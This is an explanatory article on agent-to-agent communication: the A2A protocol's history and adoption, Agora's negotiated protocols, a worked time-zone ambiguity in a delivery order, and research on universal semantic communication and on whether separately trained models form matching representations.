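Google gave the A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, in June 2025. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it two months later. The first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also looks after MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). According to Rijo, the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was close to release.

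The main argument for a common standard is that it saves developers work. Without one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), developers had to write separate code for every pair of agents. Twenty firms that all wanted to deal with each other would need 190 such connections, but with a common standard each firm would write only one. The standard saves less work if it keeps changing. Ghumare warns that almost all guides from 2025, including his own, now give the wrong details. A client built for version 0.3 gets an error from a version 1.0 agent unless the agent's developer also supports the older version.

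More than 150 organisations back A2A, up from about 50 when Google announced it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, also gives examples of its use. Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS system. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start messages and calls through those assistants. The cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A agents. The foundation has an interest in presenting these examples favourably, and the list of backers doesn't show how many of them use A2A every day.

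A caption in Rijo's article gives a much lower figure, with only 5 of 22 AI firms listed as users. The caption doesn't name the firms or define use, so the figure can't be compared with the 150 backers and is a weak basis for estimating adoption.

Downloads give a rough idea of how much A2A and MCP are used. The personal website veda.ng counted about 14 million downloads of A2A's Python software in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, against 328 million for MCP's. Neither number is a count of users, since one developer's automated tests can account for many downloads. The site also lists 803 downloads of A2A's JavaScript software against 198 million for MCP's, but the A2A figure seems to be for the wrong package. The site counted one called "a2a", while the official examples that Ghumare reproduces use one with a different name. MCP's lead isn't surprising, because a firm can use MCP to connect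 its own agent to its own files, while A2A is useful only when there is another agent to talk to.

Other open protocols compete with A2A or are related to it. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several, including the Agent Network Protocol, the Cisco-founded AGNTCY project for finding and identifying agents, and Agentic Resource Discovery, written by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. At least three protocols share the abbreviation ACP. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* mentions plans for an interoperability specification and for combining the separate efforts to build a registry.

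### Agents that write their own protocol

If A orders a van from B every day, it is wasteful for two language models to write and read a new message each time. Marro and colleagues designed Agora to avoid this waste. Its agents start in ordinary language. When they detect that an exchange keeps recurring, they agree on a fixed format for it and write code to handle their own side.

In Agora, two agents, A and B, record their agreement in a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. Each document is identified by its hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. When A sends a message, it includes the hash and a list of places where B can download the document. If B already has code for that protocol, it runs the code without calling its language model. Otherwise, the model reads the document and handles the message, and it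 can write code later if such messages become frequent. Other agents can reuse the document, and no central body has to approve it.

In one demonstration, an agent based on Meta's Llama-3-405B managed bookings for guided tours in London and got weather forecasts from an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At first the tour agent asked for each forecast in a sentence. The two then agreed that the tour agent would send a place and a date, and the weather agent would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating this format and writing the code cost $0.043 in model fees, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average, so the agreement had saved money by the third forecast.

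The second demonstration had 100 agents, based on three companies' models. Eighty-five were assistants with requests to fulfil, and 15 offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and restaurant meals. Model fees for 1,000 requests were $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language and $7.67 when they used Agora, a reduction of 79%. Some requests passed through a chain of agents. For example, a restaurant's agent requested a driver from a delivery service, which requested information about the roads from a traffic agent. No agent had information about the whole chain, although Marro and colleagues had set up the links between agents.

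The saving depends on how often agents repeat requests. In this test, a few assistants sent a large share of the requests, only 15 agents provided services, and all agents could share protocol documents through three databases. For a single order, negotiating a protocol would cost about twice as much as asking in ordinary language. The dollar amounts reflect 2024 model prices, so the ratio is more informative.

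A matching hash guarantees that both agents have the same document, but they may still interpret it differently because each writes its own code from the text. The weather agents agreed on units, which removed the danger of confusing Celsius and Fahrenheit, but their message format gives a date, such as 2024-09-27, with no time zone. This hardly matters for a forecast in London, since both agents can assume London time, but it could matter for a delivery.

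### A valid message with two meanings

Suppose the warehouse and the school are in London, and the haulage firm runs B on a server in California. A's order has the field "deliver_by" set to 2026-11-20, a Friday. The year-first format prevents confusion between day and month. The message passes every format check, and B opens a task.

A means the end of Friday in London. B's code uses its server's clock, and Friday in California ends at 8 a.m. on Saturday in London. B finds a cheap place on a van that reaches the school at 7 a.m. on Saturday, when the server's clock shows 11 p.m. on Friday. By B's clock the delivery is an hour early, so B reports the task as "completed" even though the driver has left 40 chairs outside a locked school. Neither system has recorded an error. (Other software would get it wrong in the opposite direction. JavaScript reads a bare date as midnight at the start of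 the day in Greenwich, which is 4 p.m. on Thursday in California.)

A more capable model in place of B's code might have noticed that a school is unlikely to accept furniture at 7 a.m. on a Saturday, but the message lacked the information needed to correct the mistake, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess or ask. B can ask through A2A's "input required" state, but it will do so only if it detects that something is unclear, and the date looked complete. Under Agora, the same mistake could recur every week, because no language model reads the routine orders once both sides have written their code. Agora's agents return to ordinary language when code fails unexpectedly, but code that uses the wrong time zone would run without an error.

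Adding a time and a time zone to the format would prevent this failure. Both systems would read 2026-11-20T17:00:00+00:00 as the same moment, which is 5 p.m. in London and 9 a.m. in California. The field's name should also make clear that the value is the time of arrival.

A more general remedy is for B to repeat the order in its own terms before acting on it. If B replies "Arriving Saturday 21 November, 7 a.m. London time" and not just "Understood", A can compare this with what it wanted and object if they differ. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most had increasingly mature rules for delivering and formatting messages, but few ways to clarify or verify what a message meant. In the paper's example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, while the protocols just deliver the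 request correctly.

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has similar worries and suggests in his Communications of the ACM column *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems* that agents may need a controlled vocabulary and a way to confirm each other's intent. This would partly revive the ontologies of KQML, and Yuan, Lyu and colleagues describe the older hand-made ontologies as too rigid for open-ended settings. A modern version could be much smaller, because language models can handle most of the wording. It would mainly have to cover dates, places, units, money and what counts as a finished job, where two reasonable readings can lead to different actions.

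Without such an agreement, developers tend to fix each problem privately. After the incident at the school, the warehouse might add "all dates are in London time" to A's instructions. B would not see that line, because A2A keeps each agent's instructions hidden from the other, and the next haulage firm could make the same mistake. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues regard such private fixes as a hidden maintenance burden of the current protocols.

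## Communicating when no language is shared

Systems that exchange text or A2A messages already share English or a published format. Computer scientists Madhu Sudan and Brendan Juba asked what two intelligent parties could achieve without any common language or background. With Oded Goldreich, they proved that such parties can still cooperate if one of them can tell whether the conversation is bringing it closer to its goal. That party tries one interpretation after another until one works, which can take far too long to be practical.

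Computers spend a lot of time updating their software so that they can deal with other devices, and somebody has to write those updates. This led Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, to consider whether two machines could work out each other's behaviour instead. An early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), presents the problem as a radio message from an extraterrestrial, Alice, to a human, Bob. Hans Freudenthal had published Lincos, a language for such messages, in 1960, but it relied on the recipient being sufficiently humanlike.

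Juba and Sudan counted a conversation as a success if Bob got what he wanted from it. They did not require him to arrive at the translation that a bilingual interpreter would give him, because he might have no way to tell whether he had. Suppose he got everything right except that he swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". The conversation could still make perfect sense to both parties, and neither would be able to detect the swap.

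### Asking a stranger a hard question

In the first case, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him, but Alice can work it out. The questions come from a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer needs to remember only one line at a time.

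Bob cannot solve such problems quickly, but he can check Alice's answers with an interactive proof. Suppose Bob is colour-blind and Alice claims that two pots of paint differ in colour. He picks a pot by tossing a coin, shows her the paint and asks which pot it came from. If the colours were the same, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. By 1992 other computer scientists had proved that a fast computer with access to random numbers can check the answer to any PSPACE problem in a similar way, by asking questions that a prover making a false claim will almost certainly fail.

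Bob still doesn't know how to put his questions to Alice. Juba and Sudan have him try every possible program for talking to her. With each program he runs the interactive proof twice, once for the answer "yes" and once for "no", using the program to phrase his questions and interpret her replies. If the replies pass the check, he accepts the answer and stops. Otherwise he moves on to the next program. A wrong program usually produces nonsense, which fails the check, so a mistranslation delays Bob but rarely leads him to a wrong answer.

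This works for the hardest problems in the class, the PSPACE-complete ones, because a computer can quickly translate every other PSPACE problem into any one of them. The replies Alice must give in the proof are answers to PSPACE problems. Bob can translate those problems into the kind of question she already answers, so if Alice can solve the original problem, she can also supply the proof.

Juba and Sudan require Alice to be helpful, meaning that there is some efficient way of getting the answers from her that works whatever anyone has said to her before. This excludes an Alice who tosses a coin before each reply to decide whether to reverse it, because Bob could use her answers only if he knew the results of the tosses. Their theorem, presented in 2008, is that a single strategy for Bob works with every helpful Alice. His running time grows only moderately with the length of the question,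 at a rate that depends on which Alice he is talking to.

They also proved that the method works only for problems in PSPACE. For any problem outside PSPACE and any strategy Bob might use, there is an Alice who would help someone else solve the problem but with whom Bob fails. Bob therefore benefits only from answers he can check, however much Alice knows.

### Users, servers and goals

Most conversations have goals other than answering mathematical questions, such as getting a printer to print a page or getting haulage system B to deliver 40 chairs for warehouse system A. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the theory to goals of this kind.

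In their model, the *user* wants something and needs help from the *server*. The *world* is everything else, which in the delivery case includes the van, the road and the school. An imaginary *referee* watches the world and decides whether the user has succeeded. A *goal* consists of a description of how the world can behave and the rule the referee applies. For system A, the rule might be that 40 chairs are inside the school by 5 p.m. on Friday. Because the rule concerns chairs and not messages, it stays the same whatever language B uses.

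Goldreich and colleagues mostly consider goals that repeat forever, such as a delivery every week. The user achieves the goal if it fails only a finite number of times. A server is *helpful* if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it from any starting point, including the middle of a muddled conversation. B is therefore helpful if some strategy would get a client's deliveries made, even if A doesn't know that strategy.

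*Sensing* is a test the user can run to check its own progress, which gives a positive or negative signal. The test must be safe, meaning that negative signals keep coming whenever the user is failing, and viable, meaning that they eventually stop once the user has the right strategy for its server. A test that always gives a positive signal is viable but useless, because it never signals failure.

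In the previous section, B reported a task as "completed" while the chairs were outside a locked school. That report would be an unsafe test for A, because B can send it every week even if A's goal isn't met. A receipt that the school's caretaker signs and dates would be much safer, as long as the caretaker is honest and sends it directly to A.

Under the main theorem, one universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in a group if two conditions hold. First, a computer can list the possible strategies. Second, for each server, there is a user strategy whose sensing is viable with that server and safe with every server in the group. The second condition is stronger than helpfulness alone.

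The universal user starts with the first strategy on its list. It allows a grace period for the server to recover from earlier confusion, then moves to the next strategy if it receives a negative signal. Safety ensures that the user never stays with a failing strategy forever, and viability ensures that it keeps the right one once it finds it. If the test sometimes gives false alarms, the user must occasionally return to earlier strategies. Goldreich and colleagues call this "try and check" and point out that people do it all the time.

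### Why the user needs feedback

The same paper gives an example of two printers that accept one bit at a time. The first prints the bit it receives, and the second prints the opposite. Both are helpful, because a user that knows which printer it has can send its bits unchanged to the first or reversed to the second. A user that doesn't know, and never sees the output, cannot succeed with both, because one of them will print the wrong result for any bit it sends.

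Now suppose the user learns from the world whether the last bit was printed correctly. The user begins by sending its bits unchanged and starts flipping them after the first report of failure. This single strategy works with both printers, even though neither printer has changed.

In Sudan's example, a traveller in a foreign city has the same problem. Any interpretation of a resident's directions will lead somewhere, but a traveller who can't recognise the destination can't tell that an interpretation was wrong, and so can't correct it.

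Feedback can come from the other party rather than from the world, as when Alice gives Bob a proof that he can check. Some goals need no feedback at all, because wrong attempts do no harm. Suppose a printing job succeeds if the right page comes out at some point, however many spoiled pages come out with it. The user can then send each page in every format on a list, and add one format to the list with each job. Once the right format is on the list, every job succeeds, though the user never learns which format worked. Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is necessary for a task that the user must complete once, in a limited time, but not for every goal that repeats without end.

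### The cost of the search

If the right interpretation takes L bits to describe, there are 2ᴸ candidates of that length, and the user may have to try nearly all of them. At one trial per second, the 1,048,576 candidates for 20 bits would take 12 days, and those for 40 bits would take about 35,000 years. Bob's search is even slower, because he doesn't know how long to run each program and has to keep going back to earlier ones to give them more time. Juba and Sudan's draft gives a time limit that grows with 2⁴ᴸ for one simple way of organising his search.

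Goldreich and colleagues proved that any strategy that works with every helpful server must have exponential overhead with some of them. Any helpful server can be protected with a password of L random bits, so that it ignores every message that doesn't begin with the password. It still counts as helpful, because a user that has the password can use it. A user without the password gets no reply until it guesses correctly, so each failed guess rules out only that password.

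After 2ᴸ⁻¹ messages, the user has tried at most half of the L-bit passwords, so the chance that it has failed every time is at least one half. Averaged across all passwords, it therefore fails at least 2ᴸ⁻² times, so at least one password must cause that many failures. For a 20-bit password, that is 262,144 failures.

This calculation is correct if the referee gives a verdict after every message. The general theorem gives a much smaller figure, 2 to the power (L − 3)/2, or about 362 failures for 20 bits. This is because it must also cover goals in which the referee often postpones its verdict, and Goldreich and colleagues count failures in a way that gives little weight to long waits. The user still has to send just as many messages.

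A related argument applies to Bob's hard questions. Suppose Alice stays silent and Bob announces an answer before he has had time to try every password. A helpful Alice with one of the untried passwords would also have stayed silent, so his answer has to be reliable. But then Bob has solved the problem without help. The argument therefore depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution.

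Both arguments apply to servers that give no feedback until the whole password is right. Many real servers give partial feedback, which can greatly shorten the search. Suppose that A's order has four fields and that B might expect any of 32 formats in each. There are 32⁴ = 1,048,576 combinations, so this is again a 20-bit search. If B rejects bad orders without explanation, A may have to try every combination, but if B reports which fields it could not read, A can change all the wrong fields at once and will need at most 32 orders.

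Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that for some natural groups of servers, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the right strategy's position on the list, so a search that would have taken a million trials would take about 20. They describe their universal strategy as a proof that the task is possible and advise against using it. They recommend that designers give users a way to sense progress.

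### Compatible beliefs

A user can also save time by trying likely interpretations first. If its first guess is right, it doesn't need to search further, and if all its guesses are wrong, it can still go through the full list.

In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) built a theory on the idea that a cooperative designer picks conventions that others are likely to guess. For example, PostScript printers expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". These ten characters take up 80 bits, so a blind search would involve about 10²⁴ candidates, but a programmer who knows about printers would try this string almost at once. Juba and Sudan argued that a server with a random password is slow to reach because its designer wants to keep strangers out, so the delay shouldn't count as a failure of communication.

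To measure this, Juba and Sudan describe both parties' expectations as probabilities over user strategies. Q(u) is the weight that the server's designer gives to strategy u among the users the server is meant to serve. P(u) is the weight that the user gives to u when it imagines what a typical server would accept. The agreement between them is

α(P, Q) = Σᵤ min{P(u), Q(u)}

where the sum runs over all strategies. It is 1 if the two sets of expectations are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

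Suppose A must guess how B writes dates. A expects the day first with 75% probability and the year first with 25%. B's designer provided for clients that put the month first (75%) or the year first (25%). Only the year-first format overlaps, so the agreement is 0.25. If A picks formats at random according to its own expectations, it will need four attempts on average.

In the theorem, the user picks strategies at random from P and checks the results, as Bob did. The user's running time is roughly the time the server takes with the users it was designed for, multiplied by 1/α². One factor of 1/α comes from the number of strategies the user has to try before it finds a good one. The other is there because some of the strategies the server supports may be slow, so the user has to allow extra time for each one it tries. Ignoring some smaller factors, an agreement α of 0.25 makes the exchange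 about 16 times as slow, and an agreement of one in a thousand about a million times as slow.

A user unsure which of two theories about the server is right can give half its weight to each, which slows it down only by a constant factor. But if it has no useful expectations and spreads its weight over all possible programs, its agreement with a server that accepts a single L-bit program is only about 2⁻ᴸ/L², or one in 420 million for 20 bits, and the time it needs again grows exponentially with L.

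Servers can help by accepting many kinds of user. Juba and Sudan describe a server that can quickly serve an exponentially large number of user strategies because each user first states what kind of problem it will send. They compare this to a USB port, where a device identifies itself as a printer or a memory stick and the port then follows the right instructions. The user and server still need a common convention, but only for the opening message. A2A's Agent Card works similarly, except that the server describes itself.

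The theory doesn't explain where compatible expectations come from. Juba and Sudan suggest that parties form them by generalising from earlier conversations. Language models have an obvious source in the human text they learn from, and they would have another if separate training led them to similar concepts.

### Sharing a dictionary but not expectations

Two systems that speak the same language can still misunderstand each other if they have different expectations about what the other is likely to say. Short messages depend on these expectations. If systems A and B each ranked all possible messages from most to least likely, A could send just a number, with 1 for the most likely message, 2 for the next and so on. But if A ranks a request for Friday delivery first and B ranks a request for Thursday delivery first, A will send "1" to ask for Friday and B will schedule the delivery for Thursday.

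Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, designed a code that tolerates such differences. The average length of a message, in bits, is at most

H(P) + 2D + C

The table defines the symbols and gives values for an example with a million possible messages, in which the parties' probabilities differ by at most a factor of four.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
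| P(m), Q(m) | the probabilities that the sender and the receiver give to message m in advance | within a factor of 4 of each other |
| H(P) | the entropy of P, the sum of P(m) × log₂ 1/P(m) over all messages; roughly the average length if both parties knew P | 5 bits |
| D | the limit on the difference, in bits: for every message, neither probability is more than 2ᴰ times the other | 2 bits, since 2² = 4 |
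| C | a constant | 2 bits |

With D = 2, the limit is H(P) + 6, or 11 bits in this example. Numbering the million messages in a fixed order would take 20 bits.

The code requires *shared randomness*, which here means that both parties start with the same random dictionary. For every possible message, the dictionary lists one random string of one bit, one of two bits, one of three bits and so on. Nobody needs to know P or Q to make it. Many messages share the same short strings, so short strings are ambiguous, like short sentences in ordinary language.

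To send a message m, the sender sends the shortest of m's strings that is clear enough. In the example, m must be more than 16 times as likely, according to P, as any other message with that string. (In general, the factor is 2²ᴰ.) The receiver looks up all messages with the string and picks the most likely one according to Q.

Suppose A gives a Friday delivery a probability of 0.64 and a refund request, the only other message with the same string, a probability of 0.03. A can use the string because 0.64 is more than 16 × 0.03 = 0.48. B's probability for the Friday delivery may be as low as 0.64/4 = 0.16, and its probability for the refund request may be as high as 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. Even in this worst case, B picks the Friday delivery.

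The length limit follows from counting the messages that could be mistaken for m. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 2²ᴰ/P(m) other messages are likely enough to cause this confusion. Distinguishing m from them takes about log₂ 1/P(m) + 2D bits. The first term averages to H(P), and the constant C covers rounding and the chance that two random strings match.

Juba, Kalai and colleagues also show that no code can do better than H(P) + D for every P. With D = 2, the best possible guarantee is therefore between H(P) + 2 and H(P) + 6. They prove that an efficient code must be ambiguous. If every string had only one meaning, some of the million messages would need about 19 bits even when the receiver was already certain which message was coming.

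Such a dictionary would be far too large to store, but the parties can compute a suitable one from two shared random numbers. For a million messages, each number needs at most 21 bits, so two developers could easily publish them along with a message format. Sudan still considers the need for shared randomness a weakness.

The sender also needs a value for D. If it doesn't know D, Juba and colleagues suggest that it start with a small value and add a checksum, a short number computed from the message that lets the receiver detect most errors. Detecting errors this way is again a form of sensing. If decoding fails, the sender tries again with a larger D.

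The code treats all misunderstandings as equally bad, although confusing Friday with Thursday is much less serious than confusing a delivery with a cancellation. It also keeps P and Q fixed during an exchange. Brochhagen's *Signaling Under Uncertainty* instead models speakers who adapt their use of language to each other over repeated conversations.

### Where the theory does not apply

If there is a way to work with a partner, the universal strategy finds it. But suppose B understands A perfectly and falsely replies that Thursday's van has no room. No interpretation of B's messages will get the chairs delivered, yet A can't conclude this however many times it fails, because its list of interpretations is infinite. Still, B can't easily convince A that the chairs have been delivered. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a strong form of safe sensing works with a wide enough range of helpful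 servers, it is also safe with every other server, including hostile ones.

According to Goldreich and colleagues, if two parties with different goals could each achieve their own goals with an interpreter, they can also do so without one, after some initial misunderstandings. Parties whose interests are opposed need an agreement, because an interpreter would not help them.

The theory also assumes that the user can recover from its mistakes. It allows any finite number of failures, and the right strategy has to work from whatever state the earlier attempts have left behind. But one misread order could send 4,000 chairs to the school or cancel a contract, and the warehouse might be bankrupt long before the 300,000th trial. Goldreich and colleagues describe two features that limit the damage. A reset command makes the server forget the conversation so far, and exploration lets the user practise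 on small invented cases that have no effect on its real business. Together, these limit the number of real failures to a constant, which may still be large. For A and B, exploration would require B's developer to support test orders that never reach a driver.

When feedback is delayed, each mistake does more harm. If A orders chairs every week but learns only from a quarterly audit whether they arrived, it can miss 13 deliveries before discovering that an interpretation was wrong. Sometimes there is no feedback at all. Suppose A also wants B to keep the school's address confidential. The chairs will arrive on Friday whether or not B sells the address, so A could try every interpretation of B's assurances without finding out which of them, if any, kept the address private.

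## Whether separately trained systems form matching concepts

Two systems without a common language could skip most of the search for an interpretation if they already had similar concepts. Separately trained language models seem to organise the same items in similar ways, and researchers have translated between the embeddings of different text models without any matched examples. Text models and image models match much more loosely. It is still unclear how much of the match comes from the world itself and how much from the human data these models learn from.

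### Minsky's argument from limited resources

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that humans could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals. Experience is useful only if some part of a scene recurs, and a mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole would hardly ever see the same thing twice, since a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of them.

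Minsky also thought that some ideas have no close alternatives. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he worked through the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple processes first will find counting long before it finds anything that merely resembles it. Arithmetic is also hard to alter slightly. If someone declares 139 and 145 to be the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, and the numbers no longer work for counting objects.

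Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution. They are most convincing for arithmetic, where an almost correct version fails at once. He only suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals. A concept like "depot" has many workable alternatives, since a haulage firm could draw the line between a depot and a warehouse in several places and still run its vans. Two systems may also share a concept but encode it differently, as different sets of rules produced the same counting in Minsky's machines.

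### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either would recover that same world.

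Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations, because each must be good enough for all the tasks. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, so large networks are less likely to use their extra capacity for needlessly complicated ones. This last reason resembles Minsky's point that a search through simple processes keeps turning up the same few ideas.

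They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. It applies to models that learn to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, such a model f gives two items a and b embeddings whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the items, and P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose vans appear in 10% of situations, depots in 5% and both in 2%. The ratio is 0.02/(0.10 × 0.05) = 4, so vans and depots occur together four times as often as they would by chance. If each situation had exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither left anything out, the ratio would be the same in photographs and captions. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same dot products, although one model's coordinates might be rotated relative to the other's.

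Real captions leave out a great deal, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that two models can't converge fully if they receive different information. For example, a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". But their study of colours gave the theory some support. They arranged colours by how often those colours appear close together in photographs, and colour words by their embeddings in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

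### Counting shared neighbours

Models use lists of different lengths with unrelated coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together. Both models receive the same n items. For each item i, S₁(i) is the set of its k nearest neighbours in one model and S₂(i) is the corresponding set in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours the two sets have in common:

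m = (1/n) Σᵢ |S₁(i) ∩ S₂(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3. One model's nearest neighbours of "depot" are "warehouse", "garage" and "lorry", and the other's are "warehouse", "lorry" and "station". The two lists share two of their three words, so "depot" scores 0.67. The score is 1 if all the neighbours match.

In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using k = 10 and giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. Language models that were better at predicting text generally shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16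 meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences.

### Describing items by shared reference points

If the similarities between items match across two systems, the systems can use them to communicate. Moschella and colleagues proposed replacing an item's coordinates with a *relative representation*, which lists the item's cosine similarities to a set of reference items, called anchors, that both systems have encoded.

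The table adds anchors to the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, this time between systems A and B. Both systems use "warehouse" and "school" as the anchors.

| Word | Coordinates in A | Coordinates in B | Similarity to "warehouse" and "school", in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| warehouse (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −0.6) |
| school (anchor) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, 1) |
| depot | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
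| classroom | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

A would decode B's raw coordinates for "depot" as "school". B instead sends the similarity of "depot" to "warehouse", which is (−0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8, and to "school", which is (−0.6 × −0.8) + (0.8 × −0.6) = 0. A calculates the same pair, (0.8, 0), for its own "depot", so it identifies the concept correctly.

A developer can therefore train a program on relative descriptions from one model and use it with another without retraining. Huh and colleagues report that Moschella and colleagues used this method to connect an English text encoder to a French decoder.

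The method fails if the systems differ by more than a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. If B's first coordinates were all twice as large, its "depot" would be at (−1.2, 0.8) and the similarity to "warehouse" would fall from 0.8 to 0.55. Moschella and colleagues suggest that measures other than cosine similarity could handle more kinds of difference, and say that the choice of anchors needs more research. The method also depends on having anchors, so somebody has to establish a few matches between the systems before they can exchange anything.

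### Translating embeddings without matched examples

Vec2vec, a method from Jha and colleagues, needs no anchors. It learns from two collections of embeddings, one from each model, without information about which embeddings belong to the same text. Each model has its own adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a common form. A translator network shared by all the models then maps them into a common space, and output adapters convert the result into the other model's format. If u and v are two models' embeddings of one passage, the goal is

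T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v))

where A₁ and A₂ are the adapters and T is the shared translator.

Without pairs, training can't check this goal directly, so it uses three indirect tests. An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should match the original. A translator that swapped "depot" and "school" in both directions would pass this test, so the translated embeddings must also be hard to distinguish from the other model's real ones, as judged by a second network trained to tell them apart. Finally, passages that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

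The table shows results for translating from one model, Granite, into two others, GTR and GTE. The test was again to find the right passage among 8,192 candidates. Optimal transport is an older approach that matches two collections of points as a whole.

| Translation | Method | Average cosine similarity to the true embedding | Right passage ranked first | Average rank of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
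| Granite to GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| | optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| | no translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |
| | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| | no translation | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |

In the second translation, optimal transport had nearly the same cosine similarity as vec2vec, yet it almost never ranked the right passage first. Its output was close to the right embedding but usually even closer to thousands of wrong ones. The search results are therefore much stronger evidence that vec2vec preserved the meaning of individual passages than the cosine similarities are.

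These models all learned from human text, and each of their embeddings summarises a whole passage in one list of numbers. A KV cache holds far more detail, so success with embeddings doesn't guarantee success with caches.

### When translation without pairs should work

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) covers a harder case, in which the two sides may discuss different subjects and structure their messages differently. The paper proves limits on how much data a translator would need for two simplified models of language, and checks those limits on artificial data. It concludes that translating animal communication may be feasible if the animals' system is complex enough.

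Complexity helps because a wrong translation of a rich language soon produces nonsense. Suppose there are about a million possible dictionaries, and each wrong one makes half of all messages implausible. After 20 messages, about one wrong dictionary will be left on average, and after 30 there will probably be none. The receiver needs to overhear only a few dozen messages, without any reply, but it still has to check the dictionaries, and a real language would involve far more than a million. If the sender only ever says "yes" or "no", equally often, a dictionary that swaps the two words will look just as plausible as the correct one, even after a million messages.

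Embeddings have a similar problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on representation hypotheses, describes it as whether the right correspondence between two spaces can be identified from each space alone. Suppose two models each place four concepts at the corners of a square. One square fits on the other in eight equally good ways, so a translator would have to guess which is right even if the models' geometry were identical. If the concepts instead form a lopsided shape with four unequal sides, only one way fits. Identifying the right match therefore requires the arrangement of concepts to be irregular as well as similar in both models. Real text probably produces irregular arrangements, since some subjects come up much more often than others and have many more closely related concepts.

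### Problems with the measures

Much of the criticism of the Platonic hypothesis concerns how to measure a match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can seem more similar just because they are larger. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Each model represents an item as a list of numbers, and larger models usually use longer lists. When the lists are long and there are few items, even random numbers get a CKA score well above zero. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. If each model has 30 layers, they are choosing the best of 900 scores, some of which will be high by chance.

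To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers, many times. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffled data would normally produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

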